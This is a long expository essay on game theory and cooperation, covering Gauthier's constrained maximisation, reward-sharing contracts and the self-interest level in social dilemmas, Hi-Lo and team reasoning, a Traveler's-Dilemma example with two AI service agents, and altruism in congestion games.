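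Gauthier compares two kinds of players. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for itself given what it expects others to do, so it defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with those it expects to cooperate in return, and defects against everyone else. If players can see which kind they are dealing with, two constrained maximisers get 3 each, while a straightforward maximiser gets 1 against everyone it meets. Constrained maximisers therefore do better, even though they accept 3 when 4 is available.

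According to MacIntosh (2022), Gauthier holds that the correct theory of rationality is the one people would do best by obeying. On this view, an act that doesn't advance a person's aims can still be rational if forming the intention to do it leads other people to advance those aims.

Being a constrained maximiser can be better even if players sometimes misjudge each other. Suppose the other player is a constrained maximiser that cooperates with probability *q* when it faces another constrained maximiser and probability *r* when it faces a straightforward maximiser. A constrained maximiser that cooperates in this game then expects *bq*, and a straightforward maximiser expects *br* + *c*. The constrained maximiser does better if *q* − *r* is greater than *c*/*b*, which is 1/3 in the running example. If *q* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.5, the constrained maximiser expects 2.7 and the straightforward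 maximiser 2.5. If *q* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.4, the constrained maximiser expects 1.8 and the straightforward maximiser 2.2.

A CDT agent can accept this part of the argument, because becoming a constrained maximiser is an act with consequences. If one consequence is that others cooperate, a CDT agent that could change itself in this way would do so. The main objection is that when the time comes to choose, the row player can no longer affect what the column player does, and it still gets 1 more by defecting. Even if it was rational to acquire the disposition to cooperate, it doesn't follow that it is rational to act on that disposition.

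Parfit rejects that inference in general. In a case he calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, a man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that a robber can't influence him with threats. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is not. A defender of Gauthier could answer that constrained maximisers are not drugged and know perfectly well what they are doing. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether one should judge an act by its own effects or by the effects of being the kind of person who would do it. Either way, an agent that knowingly settles for 3 in order to stay true to its disposition is no longer following CDT. (If it settles for 3 because it has come to value keeping faith with cooperators, it may still be following CDT, but then its payoffs have changed after all.)

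Binmore rejects the assumption that people can read each other's dispositions, which he calls the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. He remarks that any newspaper is full of successful deceit. If he is right, *q* and *r* are too close together for constrained maximisation to be worthwhile. His evidence is about people, however, and software may be easier to read. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, mentions existing work on agents that read each other's code.

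Conitzer's main argument is that people who build AI systems have to decide things that economists usually take as given, including what an agent wants and how it makes decisions. He imagines two self-driving cars of the same make that meet on the road and can each drive aggressively or defensively. Driving aggressively is dominant, but both cars do better if both drive defensively than if both drive aggressively.

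The manufacturer could change the cars' goals so that each also gives weight to the welfare of the people in the other. But this might put off buyers. Conitzer cites Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, who argued that people would be unlikely to buy a car that did not put its occupants first. Selfish cars could then save more lives overall if more people bought them and they were safer than human drivers.

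The manufacturer could also leave the cars selfish and change how they decide. Each car would take into account that the other runs the same program and will make the same choice. Conitzer sees something right in this reasoning, but he has doubts about functional decision theory, an alternative to CDT that builds on it. Agents following that theory generally act as they would have committed themselves to act beforehand. He imagines a perfect predictor that pays an agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would otherwise do something disastrous to everyone, equivalent to a loss of $1,000. An agent following the theory would do the disastrous thing even if it learned of the arrangement only after the predictor had decided not to pay, which Conitzer finds unacceptable. The manufacturer can make its own cars drive defensively without the theory, because it writes the program for both and can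 commit them in advance.

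## Sharing among three or more players

With more than two players, a sharing contract must also specify who receives the reward each player gives up. Under reward exchange, each of *n* players keeps a share *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so it receives (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) of each other player's reward.

If *s* is 1/*n*, every player gets an equal share of the total, so each wants the total to be as large as possible, as with equal sharing between two. Willis and colleagues conclude that reward exchange can resolve any social dilemma that meets their definition, and that the self-interest level is never below 1/*n*. With a hundred players this is a weak guarantee, since each might have to give away 99 percent of its reward, but some games need far less sharing.

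### A public goods game

In a public goods game, each player decides how much of its money to put into a common pot. The pot is multiplied by *m* and split equally among all *n* players, including those who put in nothing. If *m* is more than 1 but less than *n*, every contribution raises the group's total money, but the contributor gets back only *m*/*n* of each unit it pays in.

Suppose four players have one unit each, and *m* is 1.6. Each player gets 1.6 if all contribute and keeps 1 if nobody does. If one player holds back while the other three contribute, that player gets 2.2 and the contributors get 1.2 each. Without sharing, holding back is dominant, because each unit contributed returns only 0.4 to the player who contributed it.

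Now suppose the players use reward exchange. A player who contributes one unit lowers its own reward by 1 − *m*/*n* and raises the reward of each of the *n* − 1 others by *m*/*n*. Its final reward changes by:

−*s*(1 − *m*/*n*) + (*n* − 1) × (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) × *m*/*n* = *m*/*n* − *s*

Contributing is therefore dominant if *s* is below *m*/*n*, which is 0.4 in the example. With sharing, a player still gets back *m*/*n* from the pot, because everyone receives the same amount and the player's shares in all the rewards, including its own, add up to 1. But the player's loss from contributing falls from 1 to *s*, because the other players bear the rest.

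At a kept share of 0.4, a lone defector ends up with 0.4 × 2.2 plus 0.2 of each contributor's 1.2. The total is 1.6, the same as if it had contributed. At 0.3 it ends up with 1.5, and at 0.5 with 1.7.

Willis and colleagues compare reward exchange with an earlier model by Chen and Kempe, in which players put part of their rewards into a fund that is then split equally among all players. In the example, one can calculate that each player would have to put in more than 80 percent. At 80 percent, a player would get a quarter of its own contribution back and so keep 40 percent of its own reward.

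Apt and Schäfer give the selfishness level of the public goods game as (1 − *m*/*n*)/(*m* − 1), which is 1 in the example. At that level, each player receives its own reward plus the group's total, so its own reward counts twice as much as any other player's. A kept share of 0.4 gives the same ratio, since each player holds 0.2 of every other player's reward. The two measures agree here because the gain from holding back is the same whatever the others do.

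Apt and Schäfer observe that under their formula, free riding becomes more tempting as the group grows and less tempting as the multiplier rises, and that experimental economists have found both effects. The effect of group size depends on holding the multiplier fixed. With a hundred players and a multiplier of 1.6, each player has to keep less than 0.016 of its reward. If the multiplier grows with the group, so that everyone still gets 0.4 from each unit contributed, the share each player keeps has to be less than 0.4 whatever the group's size.

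Larger groups also make it harder to get everyone to sign. Suppose three of the four players sign a contract that is binding even if the fourth stays out, and they share only among themselves. The threshold for the three is still 0.4. Below it, they contribute and get 1.2 each while the fourth gets 2.2, so each player would like to be the one who stays out. As with two players, a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs removes this temptation. Even so, Willis and colleagues concede that in games like Chicken, signing is not rational for every belief a player might hold. A player who is sure that the other will cooperate anyway expects 4 by defecting but only 3 under the contract.

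### Gifts to everyone and gifts to one neighbour

Willis and colleagues extend the earlier prisoner's dilemma to three players in two games, Symmetrical-3PD and Cyclical-3PD. As before, a player who defects gains 1. In Symmetrical-3PD, a player who cooperates gives 3/2 to each of the other two. In Cyclical-3PD, a cooperator gives the whole 3 to the next player in a ring, so player 1 gives to player 2, player 2 to player 3, and player 3 to player 1. In both games, everyone gets 3 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect.

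Reward exchange treats the two games alike. Each player receives (1 − *s*)/2 of every other player's reward. In Symmetrical-3PD, a cooperator gets this fraction of two gifts of 3/2, and in Cyclical-3PD it gets the same fraction of one gift of 3. Both come to 3(1 − *s*)/2. Cooperating costs it *s*, so it cooperates if:

3(1 − *s*)/2 > *s*, or equivalently *s* < 3/5

In Cyclical-3PD, however, half of what each player gives up is wasted. Player 2 depends on player 1 for its gift, and player 3 can't help or harm it, so the share it gives player 3 doesn't encourage anyone to help it. If player 2 instead gives the whole amount to player 1, player 1 gets back 3(1 − *s*) by cooperating. The condition becomes 3(1 − *s*) > *s*, and the threshold rises to 3/4, as in the two-player game.

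Willis and colleagues write such contracts as a reward transfer matrix, a table in which each row shows how one player divides its reward. For Cyclical-3PD, the best one is:

| | To player 1 | To player 2 | To player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From player 1** | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **From player 2** | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| **From player 3** | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The entries on the diagonal are the shares that players keep. Each row adds up to 1, so no reward is lost. To find what a player ends up with, one reads down its column: player 1 gets 3/4 of its own reward and 1/4 of player 2's. (The formula that Willis and colleagues print for the final rewards reads along the rows instead, but their method for finding the matrix uses the columns.)

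This contract gives each player a reason to cooperate, but it is not designed to compensate victims. If player 2 alone defects, the rewards are 3, 4 and 0, because player 3 gets no gift. The transfers change these to 3.25, 3 and 0.75. Player 2's payment goes to player 1, who had helped it, and player 3 receives only the usual quarter of player 1's reward. Under reward exchange with a kept share of 3/5, player 2 would also end up with 3, but player 3 would get 1.4.

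In Symmetrical-3PD, targeting doesn't help. A player who keeps 3/5 of its reward loses 3/5 by cooperating, while each of the other two players gains 3/2. To offset its loss, it needs shares in their rewards that add up to 2/5. Each of the three players gives away 2/5, which is just enough for everyone to receive 2/5. It doesn't matter who gives to whom, as long as everyone receives that much. If they all kept more than 3/5, they would give away too little to offset everyone's losses.

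The general self-interest level is found by taking the smallest share that any player keeps under each matrix that makes cooperation dominant, then choosing the largest of these values. At this level, at least one player is typically indifferent between cooperating and defecting, as at the two-player threshold. The level is 3/5 for Symmetrical-3PD and 3/4 for Cyclical-3PD.

### Finding the least sharing that works

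For games without such a simple pattern, Willis and colleagues find the matrix with a linear program, a standard method for choosing numbers to maximise one weighted sum while keeping other weighted sums within limits. The unknowns are the *n*² entries of the matrix and an extra number, *z*. The program makes *z* as large as possible while requiring every player to keep a share of at least *z*, so it maximises the smallest share any player keeps.

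Every entry must lie between 0 and 1, and every row must add up to 1. The remaining constraints make cooperation dominant by requiring that each player's final reward from cooperating be at least as large as from defecting, whatever the others do. Because the game's rewards are known, each of these constraints compares two weighted sums of the unknown shares.

Each of the other *n* − 1 players can cooperate or defect, so there are 2^(*n* − 1) combinations to check for each player, or *n* × 2^(*n* − 1) in all. This means 12 conditions for three players, 5,120 for ten and about 16 billion for thirty. The table of rewards grows just as quickly, and for thirty players it contains about 30 billion numbers. On a laptop, Willis and colleagues solved one family of games in 0.02 seconds with 8 players and in 86 seconds with 17. Each added player multiplied the time by about two and a half (they round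 this to three).

They also tried the program on a three-player game with irregular rewards. Reward exchange works only if everyone keeps at most 0.364 of their own rewards, while the best matrix lets everyone keep 0.487. Player 1 is the most tempted to defect, and in one situation gains 7 by doing so while each of the others loses 4. In the best matrix, players 2 and 3 each give player 1 about 0.43 of their rewards and give each other only about 0.09. Targeting can therefore help when some players are more tempted than others, as well as when players affect only some of the others.

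Many larger games have enough symmetry to be solved by hand. In Cyclical-3PD, for example, every player is in the same position, so each row of the matrix is the first row shifted along, and only one row has to be found. For games with many steps, *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* estimates the level under reward exchange by training agents.

### How the threshold changes as players are added

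If a cooperator's gift of 3 is split among everyone else, each of the other *n* − 1 players receives 3/(*n* − 1). Under reward exchange, the cooperator gets back (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) of each of these gifts, or 3(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) in total. It cooperates if this is more than *s*:

3(1 − *s*) > *s*(*n* − 1), or equivalently *s* < 3/(*n* + 2)

The threshold is 3/4 for two players, 3/5 for three and 1/4 for ten. In general, it is *b*/(*b* + (*n* − 1)*c*), where *b* is the total benefit, *c* is the cost and *n* is the number of players. The same formula applies to the public goods game. In the four-player example, contributing one unit costs the contributor 0.6 and gives the others 1.2 in total, so the threshold is 1.2/(1.2 + 3 × 0.6), or 0.4.

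The threshold falls because the same gift is spread over more people, each of whom returns a smaller part of it. If a cooperator instead gave the full 3 to every other player, the threshold would stay at 3/4 regardless of the number of players. Apt and Schäfer's formula for the prisoner's dilemma with *n* players, *c*/(*b*(*n* − 1) − *c*), describes a game of this kind, where *b* is the benefit to each of the others. The selfishness level given by this formula falls as players are added, because it applies to a larger total.

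To separate the number of players from the pattern of who affects whom, Willis and colleagues build games from graphs, in which each point is a player and each line joins two players who affect each other. (In the ring, the effect runs one way.) A player chooses one act and uses it in a small game with everyone it is joined to. The small game can be the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt, with the rewards used earlier for two players. They study four graphs:

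- In Cyclical, each player's reward depends on its own act and on that of one neighbour.
- In Symmetrical, everyone plays with everyone, and each player receives the average of its results.
- In Circular, everyone also plays with everyone, but the players stand in a circle and the stakes halve with each step of distance.
- In Tycoon, one player plays with all the others and adds up its results, while the others play only with the tycoon.

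Under reward exchange, all four have the same threshold, which is 3/(*n* + 2) with the prisoner's dilemma and 2/(*n* + 1) with Chicken or Stag Hunt. Willis and colleagues explain that this threshold depends only on the ratio of a defector's gain to the group's loss, which the small game fixes regardless of the graph. The thresholds differ once players can choose who receives their rewards. The table gives the thresholds for the prisoner's dilemma. The entries for Circular with three and eleven players are calculated from the rules of the game, and the others follow from the formulas of Willis and colleagues.

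| | 3 players | 11 players | Very many players |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward exchange, any of the graphs** | 3/5 | 3/13 | close to 0 |
| **Best matrix, Cyclical** | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| **Best matrix, Circular** | 3/5 | 0.44 | 3/7 |
| **Best matrix, Symmetrical** | 3/5 | 3/13 | close to 0 |
| **Best matrix, Tycoon** | 3/5 | 3/13 | close to 0 |

In Circular, players do best to share rewards only with their two nearest neighbours, although everyone affects them a little. With very many players, the stakes of a player's games add up to almost 2, and it gains that much, before sharing, by defecting. If it cooperates, each nearest neighbour gains 3/2. If each player keeps a share *s* of its own reward and splits the rest equally between its two nearest neighbours, the cooperating player gets back 2 × 3/2 × (1 − *s*)/2. This exceeds 2*s*, roughly what it would keep of its gain from defecting, if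 *s* is below 3/7. Distant players cooperate because their own neighbours share rewards with them.

In Tycoon, the limit comes from the tycoon's reward, because each of the other players needs a share of it before cooperating and the tycoon has only one reward to divide among them. With Chicken or Stag Hunt as the small game, the order is much the same. The best matrix allows 2/3 in Cyclical at any size and at least 1/3 in Circular, but close to 0 in the other two when there are many players.

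Willis and colleagues conclude that, as the group grows, the level stays stable if players mainly affect a neighbourhood, and tends to zero if each player affects more and more others. This seems right for their games, in which the benefit of cooperating doesn't grow faster than its cost. It wouldn't hold for a public good that benefits each newcomer as much as everyone else, at no extra cost to the contributors.

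### Too Many Cooks in Prison

The largest total requires everyone to cooperate in all these games, but in the three-player game of Willis and colleagues mentioned earlier, it requires one player to defect. That game has the rewards of Symmetrical-3PD, except that everyone loses 1 if all three do the same thing. Willis and colleagues compare the players to people deciding whether to pay their taxes. The government spends the first revenue on valuable projects but wastes some of the money if everybody pays.

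| | Without sharing: defector, cooperator | Total | With *s* = 3/5: defector, cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody defects** | –, 2 | 6 | –, 2 |
| **One defects** | 4, 1.5 | 7 | 3, 2 |
| **Two defect** | 2.5, 0 | 5 | 2, 1 |
| **All defect** | 0, – | 0 | 0, – |

Without sharing, a player never does worse by defecting. With a kept share just below 3/5, a player wants to defect if both of the others cooperate, and wants to cooperate if at least one of them defects. This leaves three equilibria, one for each possible lone defector, and all three give the largest total. (At exactly 3/5, it is also an equilibrium for two players to defect, because each of them is indifferent.)

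As in the two-player game that needed a lone defector, the players have no basis for choosing between these equilibria. Suppose each player thinks that the other two cooperate independently, with the same probability. When the kept share is 3/5, a CDT agent cooperates if this probability is below 1/2 and defects if it is above 1/2. Three agents with the same estimate will therefore all cooperate and get 2 each, or all defect and get nothing.

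A lottery that picks one player to defect would solve the problem. If the others expect that player to defect, nobody gains by ignoring the lottery, and each player's expected payoff before the draw is 7/3. Willis and colleagues accept reward exchange at 3/5 as a solution for players who have such a device.

Otherwise, the players can agree beforehand who will defect and write an unequal contract. In the matrix that Willis and colleagues find, player 1 keeps 3/11 of its reward and gives 4/11 to each of the others. Players 2 and 3 also keep 3/11 each, but give the remaining 8/11 to each other and nothing to player 1. Defecting is now best for player 1, though it ties with cooperating if both others defect, and cooperating is dominant for players 2 and 3. Player 1 earns 4 and ends up with about 1.1 after sharing, while the others end up with about 3 each.

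The players have to share this much because cooperating must be best for players 2 and 3 even if player 1 breaks the plan and cooperates. In that case, if player 3 also cooperates, player 2 could gain 2 by defecting, while the others would lose only 1/2 each. But player 1 has no reason to break the plan, since it receives nothing from the others and earns at least as much by defecting. If players 2 and 3 can rely on player 1 to defect, one can calculate that each player can keep up to 9/13. Player 1 then gives 2/13 to each of the others, players 2 and 3 give each other 4/13, and the three end up with about 2.8, 2.1 and 2.1. Most of the sharing in the original matrix is therefore needed only in case player 1 cooperates, which a rational player 1 would have no reason to do.

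### Fairness

The contract that requires the least sharing can divide the rewards in a way that some players would reject. In the scaled prisoner's dilemma mentioned earlier, Willis and colleagues triple all of the row player's rewards and subtract a tiny amount from its reward for defecting alone, so that mutual cooperation gives the largest total.

| | Rewards | Rewards if each keeps 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
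| **Both cooperate** | 9, 3 | 6, 6 |
| **Row cooperates, column defects** | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |
| **Row defects, column cooperates** | just under 12, 0 | just under 6 each |
| **Both defect** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The row player gains about 3 by defecting and reduces the column player's reward by 3. To cooperate, it must receive as large a share of the column player's reward as it keeps of its own, so if the column player hands over half, the row player can keep only half. The column player needs a much smaller share of the other's reward, because it gains 1 by defecting and reduces the row player's reward by about 9. If it keeps half of its own reward, it needs only 1/18 of the row player's.

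This leaves 8/18 of the row player's reward that neither player needs as an incentive to cooperate, which Willis and colleagues call excess reward. The row player would want to defect if it kept this share, so it has to give it to the column player. Both therefore end up with 6, even though the row player produced most of the value.

Excess reward leaves much more room for choice in Tycoon. With five players and the prisoner's dilemma, the tycoon earns 12 and the others earn 3 each if all cooperate. Each player can keep at most 3/7 of its own reward. If the other players give the tycoon everything they give up, all five end up with what they earned. Under reward exchange, the tycoon ends up with about 6.9 and the others with about 4.3 each. Cooperation is equally secure under both contracts, so the general self-interest level is no reason to prefer either.

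Willis and colleagues propose, as one remedy, giving the excess to an extra participant, whom they call the lawyer. The lawyer later pays it out to players who cooperated, using a rule agreed in advance. A player can then get some of its own money back without being rewarded for defecting. In the scaled prisoner's dilemma, the row player has 6 and the column player has 2 before the lawyer pays out the remaining 4. If the rule is to bring the row player's reward as close as possible to twice the column player's, the lawyer gives each player 2, and they finish with 8 and 4.

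Willis and colleagues also mention the Shapley value, which pays each player its average contribution to the groups it could join. If the most each player can guarantee alone is its reward from mutual defection, 3 for the row player and 1 for the column player, the Shapley value works out to 7 for the row player and 5 for the column player. None of these rules follows from the aim of making cooperation dominant, so the players have to agree on one separately.

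The row player might prefer to give up the exact welfare optimum. Willis and colleagues suggest that it could propose a contract under which it defects, the column player cooperates, and their final rewards stay in the ratio of three to one. For example, the row player could give the column player a quarter of its reward, while the column player keeps all of its own. Defecting is then dominant for the row player, and cooperating is dominant for the column player because it loses 1 but gains a quarter of about 9. They finish with almost exactly 9 and 3, the same as under mutual cooperation without transfers, and the total falls only by the tiny amount that was subtracted.

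All these divisions concern only the players who sign. Willis and colleagues warn that cooperation can harm people outside the group, as when firms collude, and their measure of welfare leaves those people out.

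## Players with nearly or exactly the same reward who still fail

If two players get the same reward in every outcome, neither can exploit the other, but they can still get less than they could have. The standard example is the game Hi-Lo, in which the players separately choose High or Low.

| | Column plays High | Column plays Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

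Let *p* be the probability that the other player chooses High. High is worth 2*p* and Low is worth 1 − *p*, so a CDT agent chooses High if *p* is above 1/3 and Low if it is below 1/3. If each player is confident that the other will choose Low, both choose Low and get 1. Both are right about each other, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

Sharing can't help players with identical rewards, because each receives as much as it gives away, whatever share they agree on. Caring about each other doesn't help either, because a weight of *w* on the other's reward multiplies every utility by 1 + *w*, which doesn't change the choice. Hi-Lo also doesn't meet Willis and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma, since a player who switches to High while the other plays Low reduces the total reward from 2 to 0. In their Stag Hunt, by contrast, cooperating always raises the total, so equal sharing makes cooperation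 dominant.

In practice, Hi-Lo is easier to deal with than the prisoner's dilemma. A player with no idea what the other will do might set *p* at 1/2 and choose High. Two CDT agents get stuck on Low only if something, such as past practice, leads them to expect Low from each other. A believable message could then be enough to move them to High, and so could an outsider's promise of payments that never have to be made.

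The players can't work out that they should play High just from knowing that both are rational. Gold and Sugden (2007) explain in *Theories of Team Agency* that rationality only requires each player to choose the best response to what it expects the other to do. If both expect High, they will play High, but if both expect Low, they will play Low. Standard game theory has no step that turns their shared preference for the High outcome into a reason for either player to expect High, even though it seems obvious that they should play it.

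### Act-utilitarians who each do the right thing

Moral philosophers found the same problem in act-utilitarianism, the view that each person should do whatever has the best consequences for everyone. Two act-utilitarians judge outcomes by the same standard, so they are like two players with identical rewards. In 1965 Allan Gibbard argued that a group can do worse than it could have even when every member does what act-utilitarianism requires. Gold and Sugden credit David Hodgson with the first use of Hi-Lo, in 1967. He used it to argue that rule-utilitarianism, which judges acts by the rules that would be best for people to follow, does not reduce to act-utilitarianism.

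Donald Regan, in *Utilitarianism and co-operation* (1980), discusses two people called Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. The world gains 10 units of value if both push, 6 if neither pushes and nothing if only one does. Suppose neither pushes. Each has done the right thing by act-utilitarian standards, because pushing alone would have reduced the value from 6 to 0. If both had pushed, each would also have done the right thing, and the world would have gained 4 more units. Two people can therefore both satisfy act-utilitarianism without producing the best outcome.

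A rule that everyone should push would not solve the problem, because if Poof isn't going to push, Whiff loses 6 units of value by following it.

Regan proposed a theory he called cooperative utilitarianism. Each person should find out who else is willing and able to cooperate, then do their part in the best plan for that group, given what everyone else is doing. If Whiff and Poof are both willing, both push. *Co-operative Utilitarianism*'s summary of the theory says that if Poof has decided on other grounds not to push, Whiff should make the best of that decision by not pushing either. The hard part is identifying the cooperators, because Whiff may be willing to push only if it knows that Poof is willing, and Poof may be waiting to learn the same about Whiff.

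Sobel (2010) notes in *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* that Regan considers only "fully objective" theories, in which a person's obligations depend on the actual situation and not on their beliefs about it, which may be mistaken. Whiff and Poof can therefore fail without being mistaken about anything. So can two CDT agents that play Low, since each has predicted the other correctly.

Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our Best*, objects that under act-utilitarianism people should react to the world as they find it, even though that world includes other moral agents, whose actions depend partly on what they think they ought to do. This is a good objection to a theory meant to guide everyone at once, because such a theory could guide both Whiff and Poof to the better outcome. It is less persuasive as advice to Whiff alone if Poof has already decided not to push.

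### Team reasoning

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden responded by changing the question a player asks. In standard game theory, each player asks "What should I do?", and in Hi-Lo the answer depends on what it expects the other to do. A player who reasons as a member of a team asks "What should we do?", looks for the combination of acts that is best for the team, and does its part. In Hi-Lo, the best combination is for both to play High.

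According to Gold and Sugden, this reasoning assumes that each player thinks of the pair as a single agent and wants the pair to do as well as possible, and that one combination of acts is better for the pair than any other. It also assumes that all of this is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, know that the other knows it, and so on.

They contrast team reasoning with theories that explain cooperation by changing the payoffs. Some assume that people dislike inequality, but that doesn't rule out Low, because the players in Hi-Lo always get equal rewards. Others assume that people return kindness. That doesn't rule out Low either, because when both play Low, each is already doing as much for the other as it can, given the other's choice.

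Changing the payoffs can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a version of Hi-Lo. In Gold and Sugden's example, each player tries to maximise the average of the two rewards. Sharing the rewards equally would give them the same incentives.

| | Rewards | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 8, 8 | 8 |
| **Row cooperates, column defects** | 0, 10 | 5 |
| **Row defects, column cooperates** | 10, 0 | 5 |
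| **Both defect** | 6, 6 | 6 |

A player who expects the other to defect gets 5 by cooperating and 6 by defecting. Cooperating is therefore not dominant, and a CDT agent cooperates only if it assigns a probability above 1/4 to the other cooperating. The running example avoids this problem because cooperating with a defector raises the total there from 2 to 4, whereas here it lowers the total from 12 to 10.

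More sharing would solve this game. A player who cooperates with a defector loses 6 and gives the other player 4, so cooperating is better if 6*s* is less than 4(1 − *s*), or *s* is below 2/5. Below that level, cooperating is also better against a cooperator, so it is dominant. The players then have to give away more than three-fifths of their rewards, even though equal sharing already makes their interests identical. More sharing would not help in Hi-Lo itself, because the players' rewards are already equal.

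Bacharach thought that whether people reason as a team depends on how they see the game. He compared the prisoner's dilemma to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. A player may notice that both would gain from mutual cooperation and see a problem "for us", or may notice the risk of being double-crossed and see a problem "for me". Hi-Lo offers no chance to double-cross anyone, so he expected it to prompt team reasoning more reliably.

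In his model, a team reasoner allows for the chance that the other player isn't one. Suppose each player has an independent probability *v* of reasoning as a team member, and otherwise defects. In the game above, a plan for team members to cooperate gives an expected average reward of:

8*v*² + 10*v*(1 − *v*) + 6(1 − *v*)²

This exceeds the 6 from mutual defection only if *v* is above 1/2. In the running example, the plan is worthwhile at any positive *v*, because even a lone cooperator raises the average from 1 to 2.

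Gold and Sugden report that the overwhelming majority of people choose High in experiments, while 40 to 50 percent typically cooperate in one-shot, anonymous prisoner's dilemmas played for money. *Testing team reasoning* also reports that nearly everyone chooses High, but calls the experimental evidence limited. These results fit Bacharach's theory but don't support it much more than its rivals. Someone who assumes the other player will pick at random also chooses High, and Gold and Sugden accept that most theories of imperfect reasoning predict the same choice. They argue that such a simple game shouldn't need an explanation based on people's mistakes.

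Team reasoning replaces the decision rule, so a team reasoner is not following CDT, even if it does exactly what a CDT agent would do. Team reasoning also doesn't always require a player to choose High. If the row player knows that the column player will choose Low, the assumptions about common knowledge fail, and the row player should choose Low under Regan's theory, as under CDT.

### An almost perfectly shared goal

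The players in Hi-Lo can at least reach the best outcome if each expects the other to aim for it. Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which two players have almost the same goal, but the only equilibrium is the worst outcome for that goal.

Two AI agents each provide part of a service and choose its quality from 0 to 7. The overall quality of the service is the lower of the two numbers, and people care only about this overall quality. Each agent's reward is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower number, or 2 if both chose the same number. This game is a version of the Traveler's Dilemma.

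If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, because the service loses 1 in quality but the agent's bonus rises from 2 to 4. The other agent then gets 6, but could get 9 by dropping to 5. The same reasoning applies at every level above 0. When both reach 0, each gets 2 and neither can go lower.

Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a CDT agent's choice here depends on what it expects the other player to do. If it is sure that the other will choose 7, it chooses 6. It chooses 0 only if it expects the other to undercut it and to expect to be undercut in turn, and so on. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms that consider only their own agent's reward would also end up at 0.

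A bonus much smaller than 4 brings the agents' goals closer together but still leads to the same failure. An agent that undercuts gains half the bonus and loses one step of quality, so any bonus worth more than two steps gives it a reason to undercut. If the agents can adjust quality in steps of 0.01, a bonus of 0.03 is enough to bring the quality down from 7 to 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld conclude that aligning each agent with human goals is not enough to align the system they form. They also suggest another reading, in which each agent perfectly serves a different group of people and the groups want slightly different things.

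If the agents share rewards and each keeps a share *s* of its own, the agent that chose the lower quality ends up with 4*s* of the bonus and the other gets 4(1 − *s*). If both choose the same quality, each still gets 2. The table shows how an agent's final reward changes if it alone moves one step away from a quality both had chosen.

| Kept share | One step down | One step up |
|---|---|---|
| **1 (no sharing)** | +1 | −2 |
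| **3/4** | 0 | −1 |
| **0.6** | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| **1/2** | −1 | 0 |
| **0.4** | −1.4 | +0.4 |

Larger moves down are worse than a single step, and larger moves up have the same effect as a single step. Between 1/2 and 3/4, an agent therefore never gains by leaving a matching pair, so all eight matching pairs, from (0, 0) to (7, 7), are equilibria. Sharing removes the reason to undercut, but the agents now have a problem like Hi-Lo, with eight levels instead of two.

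Sharing still makes the best outcome much easier to reach. Suppose each agent keeps 0.6 and thinks the other will choose either 7 or 0. Choosing 7 is then best for an agent that gives the other more than about a 6 percent chance of choosing 7. Without sharing, choosing 7 is never best, whatever the agent expects.

At exactly 1/2, each agent's reward is the overall quality plus 2. Choosing 7 can't hurt an agent and helps if the other also chooses 7, so an agent chooses 7 if it thinks the other might. Below 1/2, the agent with the higher quality gets the larger part of the bonus, so each agent gains by offering more than the other, and (7, 7) is the only equilibrium. As in Gold and Sugden's prisoner's dilemma, the players can reliably reach the best outcome by giving away more than half.

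### Altruism and the price of anarchy

Concern for others can also create bad equilibria that selfish players would not have. Computer scientists have studied this in congestion games, where each player chooses from a set of resources, such as roads, and each resource gets slower as more players use it. The players want to keep their delays short, and the best outcome for the group has the lowest total delay.

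The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. It is 1 if every equilibrium is optimal. For a class of games, it is the highest value that games in the class reach or approach.

Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, asked how this number changes when players care about each other. Suppose each player tries to minimise its own cost plus *w* times the cost of all the others, with *w* between 0 and 1. If each extra user slows a resource by a fixed amount, the price of anarchy is:

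(5 + 4*w*)/(2 + *w*)

This is 2.5 for selfish players and rises to 3 for players who care about everyone equally.

*Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2014) gives a three-player example that reaches the bound exactly. There are three main roads and three side roads. Each player's short route uses one main road and one side road, and no two short routes overlap. Each player's long route uses the other two main roads and a different side road. The delay on a side road equals its number of users, and the delay on a main road is 1 + *w* times that number. With selfish players (*w* = 0), the total cost is 6 if all take the short route and 15 if all take the long one. If one player then switches from the long route to the short one, it shares the main road with two others and the side road with one, so its cost stays at 5. With fully altruistic players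 (*w* = 1), the totals are 9 and 27, and one player switching from the long route leaves the total at 27. In both cases, everyone taking the long route is an equilibrium.

The main roads in this example are slower when *w* is higher, so the selfish and altruistic players are playing different games. Milchtaich (2021), in *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games*, points out that bounds of this kind may compare different games, so they don't show what happens when the players of one game become more altruistic. He gives an example in which greater altruism does add a worse equilibrium to a single game.

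Each of two players chooses either road A alone or any two of roads B, C and D. When *t* players use a road, the cost to each of them is *t* + 9 on A, *t* + 2.5 on B, and 2*t* + 1 on C and on D. The table begins with the outcome that is an equilibrium only when the players are altruistic enough.

| Roads used | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 on A, player 2 on C and D** | 10 | 6 | 16 |
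| **Player 1 moves to B and C** | 8.5 | 8 | 16.5 |
| **Player 2 then moves to B and D** | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

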